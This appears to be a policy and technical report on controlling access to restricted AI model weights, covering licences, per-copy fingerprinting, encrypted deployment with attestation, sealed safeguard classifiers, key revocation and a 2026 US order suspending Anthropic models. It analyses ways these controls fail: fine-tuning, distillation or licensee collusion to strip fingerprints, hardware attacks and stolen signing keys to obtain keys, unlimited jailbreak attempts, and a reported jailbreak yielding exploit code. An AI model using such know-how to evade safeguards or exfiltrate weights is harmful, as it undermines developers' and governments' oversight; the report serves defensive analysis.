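AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, which is useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, so both have a commercial reason to restrict it. Google DeepMind released the code and weights for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024).

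Google DeepMind gives the *AlphaFold 3* weights only to people who apply through its request form. Applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, such as a university, a research institute or a government body. They may not use the weights for commercial work, train a similar model on the outputs, or share the weights outside their organisation. Google asks for an organisational email address and a website that confirms the organisation exists, and aims to answer within two or three business days. Each weights file contains an identifier unique to the application, and Google may keep records of applications and downloads to investigate breaches.

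The scheme is still running. The README for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* directs applicants to the same form, although the code now has a permissive licence. Some people who publish similar models also respect the terms. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, a Hugging Face collection, offers seven alternatives and refers users to Google for AlphaFold 3 itself.

Those seven alternatives, all licensed for commercial use, probably help prevent leaks. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, drug companies can freely use one of them, OpenFold3. Academics who don't want to install anything can use AlphaFold 3 on Google's server, with some limits on the molecules they can study. In March 2023, people who wanted LLaMA had no official hosted version and few good substitutes. The lack of a public leak doesn't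 rule out that somebody has quietly given a copy to a company.

Google has since written similar terms for another biological model, AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The code has an open licence, while the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, from December 2025, cover the weights, their outputs, and anything people derive from either.

### What a licence can do after a leak

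A licence binds only the people who accept it, so a developer needs another legal basis for making somebody who downloads a leaked model from a torrent delete it. Developers usually try copyright, but it is debatable whether copyright protects weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* states that facts, including data, generally have no copyright, and a court might see weights as numbers that a program calculated rather than something a person wrote.

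GitHub's takedown procedure can force a developer to choose between suing the uploader and letting the files go back up. If the uploader files a counter-notice, GitHub restores the files within 10 to 14 days unless the developer reports that it has gone to court. A developer that sues risks a ruling that it has no copyright in any of its models. That risk may be why Meta did not pursue the matter further in 2023, although by then a lawsuit against one repository could hardly have stopped the torrents.

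Legal threats work better against people who use their own names and don't want to fight. Heretic is an open-source project whose software strips refusals from language models. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Meta sent the project a legal notice in 2026 about its modified versions of Llama. Heretic removed them from every repository it controlled.

The developer can also sue the licensee for breaking the agreement, although even a large payment wouldn't take the model out of circulation. To sue, the developer has to know which licensee leaked the weights and prove how much the leak cost. That loss is hard to value if a university got the weights for free and the developer mainly lost control over who used them. The two sides can agree on a sum in advance, but courts in some countries refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

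The developer can also end the licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers a model that anyone may download, requires users who lose their licence to delete every copy of the model and of anything they made from it. A careful university would comply, but a developer has no practical way to check whether a dishonest licensee has deleted its copies.

Losing access to future models is probably a stronger deterrent, at least for a laboratory that depends on them. A licensee that is cut off also loses corrections, so it keeps running the old version with its flaws. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for everybody at once, whereas a fix for released weights reaches only the people who choose to install it.

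In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) sets the point of no return at the moment the public can download the weights. In a licensed release, the developer loses most of its control over a copy earlier, when it sends the copy to a licensee. It can keep some control by encrypting the weights so that the licensee can run the model but can't read the weights (see the next section).

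### Marking each copy

A leak is easier to punish if the developer knows whose copy it was. A fingerprint is a hidden mark that differs in each licensee's copy. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked, and Google DeepMind's form doesn't explain its identifier. An identifier stored as a label in the file would be easy to delete. For a language model, the developer can instead train the mark into the model's behaviour:

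1. For each licensee, the developer makes up a list of secret prompts that nobody would type by chance, and pairs each one with an equally unlikely answer. One prompt might be "Which lantern did the tortoise borrow in Trieste?", with the answer "copper seventeen".
2. It trains a separate copy of the model until that copy gives the secret answers, mixing in ordinary examples so that the rest of its behaviour changes as little as possible.
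3. It stores the pairs with the licensee's name and sends out the copy.
4. When a suspect model turns up, the developer sends it the prompts from every licensee's list and counts the secret answers that come back.
5. If the count for one list passes a threshold that the developer set in advance, the model probably came from that licensee's copy.

This test works on a model behind an API, because it only requires asking the model questions. But 200 licensees would require 200 training runs, and the developer should check each copy for damage before sending it out.

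A model can hold many such pairs. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 of them into Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small Meta model, without making it less useful. Earlier methods had managed about a hundredth as many. The pairs also persisted after further training on standard data. Because each licensee can get a different combination of pairs, a developer can distinguish far more copies than there are pairs.

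### How sure a match is

Suppose a developer assigns each licensee a list of 20 secret prompts. A clearly altered model then appears online, and it still gives 12 of the 20 secret answers on one licensee's list. Assume that a model that didn't come from that licensee's copy would give any one of these answers by chance 1% of the time, and that matches are independent.

The chance that 12 particular prompts all match is then 0.01^12, or one in a trillion trillion. There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 prompts from 20, which raises the chance of a false match to roughly 1.3 × 10^−19. The exact chance of 12 or more matches is slightly lower:

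Σ (k = 12 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−19.

That is about 1 in 8.5 billion billion. The developer could safely accept far fewer matches, even though checking many licensees' lists gives coincidence more chances:

| Matches required | Chance of a false match for one innocent licensee | Expected false matches among 200 innocent licensees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.4 |
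| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 730,000 | 0.0003 |
| 12 | 1 in 8.5 billion billion | practically none |

These figures assume that an innocent model's matches are independent of one another. If the developer writes 20 similar riddles with the same answer, an innocent model that gives that answer to one may give it to all 20. In the worst case, the matches all occur together or not at all, and the chance of a false accusation is 1%. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing prompts and answers at random and testing them on the unmarked model, other licensees' copies and unrelated models before accusing anyone.

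### Removing the mark

A leaker can try to remove the mark with further training. If each of the 20 secret answers has a 60% chance of surviving, the model will give at least five of them more than 99.9% of the time. If the training cuts that chance to 10%, the model will give at least five only about 4% of the time. A leaker could also distil the leaked model into a new one, which probably wouldn't learn the secret answers because its training data wouldn't include the secret prompts.

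Fingerprints also survive ordinary training more easily than deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks that someone hosting a stolen model could use to hide its origin. The attacks completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints are therefore much better evidence against a careless leaker, like the one Mensch described, than against a competent thief.

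Licensees can also work together. Three of them could run their copies side by side and withhold any answer on which the copies disagree. If their lists don't overlap, this blocks every secret answer, because only one of the three copies gives it. The developer can counter this by making the lists overlap, for example by giving each copy a random half of a common pool. On average, one-eighth of the pool will be in all three copies, and the licensees won't notice those pairs.

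This works only if the pool of pairs is large. With 40 pairs, the three conspirators share about five, and an innocent licensee has a 1 in 32 chance of holding the same five. Among 200 licensees, about six innocent ones would look as guilty as the conspirators. With 24,576 pairs, the conspirators share about 3,000, and nobody else is likely to hold them all.

### Whose copy, but not who leaked it

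Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked. An employee of the licensee may have posted it, as happened at Mistral's customer, or a hacker may have stolen it from a licensee that followed every rule. The leak could also have started with the developer, which had the marked file too. Finding the person responsible requires examining the licensee's records of who opened or moved the file, if it kept any.

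A leak is easier to trace when each person has their own copy. Google DeepMind's terms allow people to share AlphaFold 3's weights within their organisation, so the identifier on a leaked file may lead only to the colleague who requested them. Boston University has each user of its computing cluster request a personal copy, so the identifier would lead to one account holder, although someone could have stolen the file from that person.

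The developer also has to prove that it didn't make up the secret pairs after the leak. Before it sends out the copies, it can give an independent party a cryptographic hash of each list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. Each test reveals the prompts it uses to whoever runs the suspect model, who can block them next time. The developer can't test the model at all if a thief keeps the weights for private use.

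## Can weights run on a partner's machines without the partner copying them?

A partner can run a model without being able to read its weights, as long as the partner doesn't attack the hardware. The developer sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only into a protected part of the partner's computer, which the partner's administrators can't read. This would probably have stopped the employee who posted Mistral's model online, since there would have been no readable file to post. It works much less well against a partner willing to tamper with its servers. The developer may also never see what people ask the model.

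### Keeping a secret from the computer's owner

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while they are in a server's memory. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that users' prompts are exposed there too. Confidential computing extends encryption to memory. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to a protected region, using a key that stays inside the chip, and decrypts the data only when a calculation needs it, so an administrator who copies that region gets encrypted data.

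The protected region usually holds a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. One server can run several virtual machines under a control program called the hypervisor, and normally whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything inside them. If a virtual machine is confidential, that person can still start it, stop it or cut off its network, but can't read its memory. Large models do most of their calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), so the GPU needs a confidential mode too, and the traffic between it and the main processor has to be encrypted.

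This protection only helps if the developer can tell that it is switched on, since a partner could claim to have a protected machine and ask for the key from an ordinary one. Attestation is meant to catch this. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software can read it. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads, and the hardware signs a report of these hashes, or "measurements". The developer compares them with the values it expects. If the operator has added a line of code that writes the weights to a disk, the measurement will be different.

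The operator could also record a report from an untampered machine and resend it later from a tampered one. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, a random number it uses only once, and accepts only a signed report that includes that number.

### From encrypted file to first answer

NVIDIA has published a reference design, last revised in June 2026, that other companies can build from to run proprietary models on a customer's own machines. The design involves a developer, an operator who runs the machines, and a data owner whose requests the model answers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* divides the roles in much the same way. In a partner's own data centre, the operator and the data owner are often the same company.

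NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence:

1. The developer builds and signs a software image, which is a complete copy of everything the virtual machine will run. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy for releasing the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key server on the customer's premises.
2. The operator sets up the server, switches on the GPU's confidential mode, and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
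3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. A program inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the software, all tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware (the software built into the hardware), an altered image, revoked certificates, and a GPU in the wrong mode.
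5. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, and sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The software inside decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the service begins to accept requests.

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the virtual machine image to the software that runs the model and the few programs needed to start it, attest it and check its health. Nobody can log in to the virtual machine remotely. If something breaks, the operator can restart or replace it but can't inspect it from the inside.

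The checks are strict enough to block harmless changes. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends testing, before a system goes live, that a virtual machine can't get the key even if the operator has changed only its number of processors. A routine firmware update can also stop the model from starting, because the new measurement isn't on the approved list. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore calls for new reference values before the key server releases production keys again. An urgent security patch may have to wait for the developer's approval, and a developer with 200 partners on different servers would have a steady stream of updates to approve.

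### What each party still has to trust

The design removes the need to trust the operator's administrators with the weights, but each party still depends on the others. The table follows the division of control in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. Some entries in the last column are inferences from the gaps NVIDIA lists.

| Party | Controls | Can't see | Must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, software image, conditions for releasing the key | Requests, answers and logs, unless the data owner allows it | The chip makers, whoever administers the key server, and the operator not to attack the hardware |
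| Operator | Servers, network, power | Weights, keys, requests and answers | That the developer's image won't harm its systems, and that the developer will approve updates promptly |
| Data owner | Who uses the model, what they send, where answers go, which logs to keep | Weights and the model's internals | That the developer's image doesn't record or leak requests, that the operator keeps the service running, and the chip makers |

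Attestation gives the data owner limited protection, because it shows that the approved image is running but not that the image is harmless. NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the developer, and software that logs requests, among the problems the design doesn't solve. A data owner such as a bank could block all outgoing traffic from the virtual machine except to the key server and the bank's own applications. For sensitive uses, NVIDIA also suggests a source code review, an outside audit, or builds that a second party can reproduce from the source.

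The Canadian developer Cohere has taken up part of this idea. In September 2026 it added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs its models for one customer at a time, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud host can read the customer's data. According to Kerner, Cohere plans to make all the software that serves the model open source, so that independent auditors can check for logging and leaks. The developer of a restricted model could also open-source its serving software without publishing the weights, though it might not want to show attackers how its safeguards work together.

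Everyone also relies on the chip makers, whose products outsiders can examine only in part. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, calls the technology a major step forward but concludes that it doesn't always protect the information surrounding the data. The study also concludes that the technology's proprietary components remain hard to analyse.

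### Who runs the key server

The developer's control depends heavily on the key server, and who runs that server varies by deployment. NVIDIA's example uses one product from Fortanix, a security company, to manage attestation and another to manage keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* allows trials and managed services to use Fortanix's online service. Customers who run production systems themselves use a setup that Fortanix supports. The developer controls the policy for the model's key, and the customer controls the infrastructure. In every deployment, the parties have to name who is responsible for each part.

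The protection fails if an administrator of the key server is dishonest or an intruder takes over that person's account. If the partner's own staff run the server and can change the list of approved measurements, they could add the measurement of a tampered image, start the image, and receive the key. A developer that keeps its key server on the partner's premises should at least make sure that the partner can't change the policy alone.

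The weights would be safer if the developer, or a company independent of both sides, ran the key server away from the partner's site. The partner's machine would then have to reach it over a network, which is impossible at a site cut off from the internet, like Los Alamos. Such a site would need its key server on site, and NVIDIA advises isolated sites to store the GPU's reference values in advance. The developer could then no longer refuse the next key remotely, and would have to send someone to do it or ask the site to.

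The verifier can belong to yet another organisation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design for containers (a lighter way to package software), in which a checking service can pass the hardware evidence to online services run by NVIDIA or Intel. The chip's maker then also confirms that the chip is genuine.

### Users and speed

NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, use its confidential computing to protect model weights and company data on customers' premises. It says Deepgram, which makes voice models, also uses the technology, working with Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' recordings encrypted in regulated workplaces. NVIDIA doesn't say whether either arrangement follows the reference design or how many sites it runs at. These examples show that developers are willing to ship valuable weights this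 way, but they don't show how well the protection would resist a partner determined to copy them.

NVIDIA and Fortanix validated the reference design on Dell servers that each have eight GPUs and about 0.8 terabytes of GPU memory, too little for one server to hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example of slow theft. NVIDIA also supports confidential computing on larger systems, and the newest, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends it across 72 GPUs.

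The protection slows the model only slightly, at least in NVIDIA's own tests. NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, with the protection on and off, and measured how many tokens each GPU produced per second. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

| Requests at once | Speed lost with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Speed lost with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
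| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is accurate for some of these results, but the worst is 92.5%. At that rate, a partner would need about 8% more hardware to serve the same number of people. Much of the loss comes from sending each piece of work to the GPU securely, so small pieces slow down proportionally more. Attestation usually happens once, at startup, and doesn't slow down individual requests. NVIDIA also measured how long users wait for the first token, but left the figures out of its results table.

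A loss of a few per cent is unlikely to make anyone reject the design. The delays from approving every update are probably a bigger drawback.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer with many partners doesn't want to negotiate a separate technical arrangement with each. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for stating when and where someone may decrypt a set of weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a preview specification, a software kit for developers, and a public suite of 91 tests.

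The process resembles NVIDIA's. The partner's virtual machine asks a key server for a single-use challenge. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, signs evidence that links the challenge, the measurement of the software, and a temporary encryption key for this launch. If the evidence meets the developer's conditions, the server encrypts the weights' key so that only this launch can decrypt it, and someone who intercepts the reply can't use it on another machine.

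Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the manifest's purpose in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The customer wants to keep its records on its own machines, while the developer wants only approved software to use its weights. The manifest puts the developer's conditions next to the model in a form that software can check. Siddique also argues that an open format needs independent implementations.

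The 91 published tests check only the protocol's logic, using made-up certificates, and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 GPU and confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. A developer would have to repeat that test on the exact machine its partner plans to use.

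OPAQUE acknowledges a more serious limit. A valid signature can't show whether it came from an intact chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. A thief with that signing key could sign false evidence for an unprotected computer, and the key server would send that computer the key to the weights. A better manifest can't solve this, because the manifest relies on that evidence.

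### When the partner owns the building

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat the guarantees of confidential computing hardware.

Intel and AMD have said that physical attacks are out of scope for their processors' protections. NVIDIA explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use) from the threats its reference design covers. The design is meant to stop people who control the machine through software, such as an administrator who tries to read its memory or copy its disk.

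That limit is reasonable for a company that rents confidential machines from a large cloud provider, since the customer mostly worries about remote intruders and curious administrators, and the provider keeps strangers out of the building. But it is poorly suited to a developer that sends restricted weights to a partner's own data centre. There, the partner is the party most likely to want the weights, and it also decides who enters the server room, owns the cameras, and can remove a server under the pretext of repairing it. It can also buy an identical server and practise on that first.

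A developer can reduce this risk in several ways. It can list the individual chips that may receive the key, so that a signing key stolen from another machine is useless. It can ask for the servers to be kept in a third company's data centre, with sealed cabinets and cameras that the partner doesn't control. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" arrangement, in which the developer operates dedicated machines at the site. This gives the developer more control over the software, though not necessarily over the building.

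How much protection remains depends on the partner. A bank or a hospital has little use for stolen weights and much to lose if someone finds out, and its ordinary staff would find attacking a chip far harder than copying a file. For such partners, encrypted weights are a large improvement on the copyable licences in the previous section. A hostile government or a company building a rival model might willingly pay for an attack on the chip. To protect a head start like Glasswing's, hosted access seems the better first stage. Encrypted delivery makes more sense later, once comparable models are available elsewhere and a theft would do less harm.

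Ordinary software bugs are a risk even if nobody touches the hardware. NVIDIA excludes flaws in the software that runs the model, which must handle both the secret weights and users' text. If a user exploits a bug to make that software return parts of the weights, memory encryption won't prevent the leak, because the software is allowed to read the weights.

### Safeguards without a view of the requests

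With hosted access, the developer can read suspicious requests, compare accounts, and close the ones that break its rules. It normally can't do this under NVIDIA's design, because NVIDIA's *Scope* gives the developer no access to the customer's data, the model's answers or operating data unless the data owner permits it. This is a main attraction for the customer, but if the model can help people break into computers, it also removes many of the developer's ways to notice misuse.

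The safeguards have to be deployed with the model. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, any component that can read prompts or answers must be inside the protected environment. A classifier that screens requests has to read them, so it belongs in the signed image. NVIDIA treats such safeguards as out of scope for its design, so the developer has to build them in.

Unlike a partner whose licence lets it copy the weights, a partner with encrypted weights can't skip the classifier or train away the model's refusals without changing the image, and the key server won't release the key to a changed image. The developer can also prepare different images for different partners. For example, it could give a bank an image with strict classifiers and a vetted security firm one that permits penetration testing, and release each partner's key only to that partner's image.

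However, a sealed classifier can't do everything a hosted one does. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, so a sealed version would have to include that model's weights too, or refuse those requests. Fixing a weakness in the classifier requires a new image, a new measurement and a restart. The developer can force the partner to update by withdrawing the old image's key, but only after it learns of the weakness.

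Anthropic relies partly on retained data to catch universal jailbreaks early, but on a partner's machine someone can try jailbreaks for months without the developer noticing. A classifier that stops 99.9% of attacks is a strong defence on a hosted model that bans accounts after the tenth attempt, but not when attempts are unlimited. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 tries, and a better than 99% chance after 5,000.

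The developer can put a counter in the image that locks the service after a certain number of blocked requests. The count has to survive a restart, or the operator can use one to reset it. A clumsy test by an employee would also lock an honest customer out of the service.

Copying a model through its answers also becomes easier, even if the weights stay encrypted. NVIDIA's *Introduction* promotes the design partly as a way to depend less on metered use, and a partner without a meter can collect as many answers as its hardware produces. At ten exchanges a second, the partner would need less than 19 days to collect 16 million, the number Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories. A quota inside the image would slow the copying but take away some of what the customer is paying for.

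The two sides can compromise by sharing figures instead of text. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the developer decides which events the software reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. The image could report how many requests it answered and how many it blocked in each category. The developer could then withhold the next key until it receives that report, signed inside the virtual machine so that the partner can't edit it. If blocked requests rose suddenly, the developer could call the customer, who could check its own logs. The developer still wouldn't learn about jailbreaks that the classifier missed, and the customer would have to reveal how heavily it uses the model.

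Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards take a similar approach for hosted models. Some such arrangement also seems necessary for a restricted model on a partner's machines, because without one the developer protects its property better than it protects the public.

### Would a running model stop?

The developer can refuse to release the key again. In NVIDIA's tests, decryption must fail "during boot or startup" once the developer has disabled a key. The emergency procedure also works by stopping the release of keys. But attestation typically happens only once, at startup, and a running virtual machine already has the key and the decrypted weights in memory. NVIDIA describes no command that ends such a session, so it would most likely continue until the machine restarted. The partner controls the power supply and could avoid a restart for months.

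A decryption key is a number, so it still works after its expiry date. The software inside the image has to enforce that date by erasing the weights from memory and shutting down unless the key server renews its permission. This check is an addition to NVIDIA's design, and a developer that wants prompt revocation has to include it in the image before signing.

Suppose the developer does this with a 24-hour key. A partner starts the model at 09:00 on Monday. At 15:00 the developer learns that someone is misusing it and tells the key server to refuse all further requests from this partner. The model keeps running on its existing permission until 09:00 on Tuesday, 18 hours later, and without the extra check it would keep running after that. At ten exchanges a second, those 18 hours allow 648,000 more exchanges, over four times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

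If the developer revokes access at a random moment, a partner with a 24-hour key can keep running the model for 12 more hours on average. A one-hour key cuts this to 30 minutes, but then an hour-long failure of the key server or the network shuts down every partner's service. If the software renews a 24-hour key every 12 hours, the service can survive an outage of at least 12 hours, but the average time from revocation to shutdown rises to 18 hours. A hospital that uses the model in patient care would want a longer-lasting key, while the developer of a cyber model would want a shorter one.

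The software also needs a clock that the partner can't set back. Otherwise the partner could keep using the model after its permission expires. The developer could limit the number of answers as well as the hours, so that the permission runs out even if the clock is wrong.

The Weight Custody Manifest aims to let developers withdraw access when conditions change, and Siddique writes that a release decision has to survive software updates. If a partner restarts often, refusing it a new key would be enough to withdraw access. If a session is already running, the software in the image must request renewed permission and stop when it doesn't get it. If the partner has extracted the weights by attacking the hardware, it can run them on another machine, where no expiry date applies.

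## Who can order access withheld or withdrawn, and how is it carried out?

A developer, a host and a government can each withdraw access to a model, though none of them can cut off every access route. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What each party can reach

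A developer can close accounts on its own servers, and a host can block its own customers. A government usually holds neither the weights nor the accounts, so it has to order a company that has them to cut off access. The company can carry out that order only where it still controls access.

| Route | Developer | Host or holder | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted access | Can block a user, a customer or everyone | No separate host | Can order the developer to do the same |
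| Weights on a cloud partner's machines | Can withdraw the model through its contract | Can block an account or remove the model | Can order either company, if it has legal power over it |
| Encrypted weights in a customer's data centre | Can refuse the next key | Can switch the machine off | Can order the developer to refuse keys, even if the customer is abroad |
| Copyable weights under licence | Can end the licence and sue | Can delete its copy | Can forbid further transfers and punish holders within its reach; a copy abroad keeps working |
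| Weights at an isolated government site | Probably nothing from a distance | Can switch the machine off | Already controls the site |

A government has to restrict access to copyable weights before they are transferred, but it can restrict hosted access at any time. The US government did the latter three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### A voluntary scheme, then a directive

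On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government early access to these models and work with it to choose which trusted partners would get them next.

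Fortune (2026) described this as up to 30 days of access before "broader release". Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to any other trusted partner, so even a small first stage like Glasswing would have to wait. Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government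 directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a prompting method that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Amazon also hosts Claude, and as a host it could have removed Fable 5 only from its own service, but its research contributed to an order that also cut off every other host's customers.

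Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day and left its other models running. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Quartz reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' warning.

Companies that pass requests on to Anthropic had to act too. Vercel, whose AI Gateway service connects software to models from many developers, suspended Fable 5 there for all users and didn't know whether the model would come back, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

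### How the models came back

The government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, counted more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, while Berker (2026) put the number at around 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. This order makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the models, because it knew which organisations were on the list but could hardly know who was using Fable 5.

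The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and then to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about readmitting the rest of the Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A developer may keep seeking the government's agreement even after it no longer legally needs a licence.

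To get access to Fable 5 restored, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

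The government published no conditions for restoring access. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked for them in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who would decide, what evidence the department had, and whether other models had the same abilities. When Mythos 5 came back, Axios reported that it still wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Unlike the model stage gate described earlier, this process had no public grounds for moving forward again, though the government had grounds for going back a stage.

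### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved partners

The US government intervened before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

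OpenAI began the preview the next day. It gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a stronger government role in a memo to staff, saying that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. If Altman was right, officials could veto customers, not just see who they were. OpenAI never published the terms, so the evidence for a veto is Altman's memo and unnamed sources.

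The preview partners used the model through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz also listed Amazon Bedrock as a way to access it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

OpenAI had a much easier technical task than Anthropic. It started with no users and admitted about 20 named companies, while Anthropic had to find and remove every user in a banned category from a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer can enforce a list of permitted customers without knowing anything about anyone else, but it can enforce a ban on a category of people only if it can classify every user.

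### What a nationality rule would have needed

A developer can enforce a rule only as precisely as it and its intermediaries can tell users apart. In the earlier example, a bank employee uses a vendor's code-checking tool. If that tool ran on Fable 5 through a cloud host, blocking only foreign nationals would have required records that each organisation in the chain probably didn't have or didn't share.

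| Organisation | What it already knows | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Which employee is logged in | The citizenship or residence status of every employee and contractor with access, linked to each login |
| Software vendor | Which bank is asking, and any user details that the login passes on | A mark from the bank on each request showing that the user is permitted, and status records for its own staff |
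| Cloud host | Which vendor's account sent the request | The same mark, forwarded by the vendor, a check that rejects requests without it, and status records for its own staff who can use the model |
| Anthropic | The accounts of its direct customers | The status of every direct user and of its own staff, and evidence that each host rejects unmarked requests |

A user's location wouldn't have been a good way to decide who could have access, because Anthropic had to block a French engineer in Texas but could serve an American in Paris. Even a passport isn't always enough, because US export rules generally treat a foreign citizen with US permanent residence as a US person.

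Anthropic's vetting programme would help establish citizenship for only some users. An individual's photo ID may be a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship, and Anthropic leaves organisations to vet their own team members.

Much of the use is also automatic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a foreign employee can reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an AI agent that sends requests on its own. A program might call the model under another name or switch to it when its usual model fails, and a managed service might keep sending it requests after the customer has stopped. The firm advises companies to find all these connections, block or reroute them, and record when they did so.

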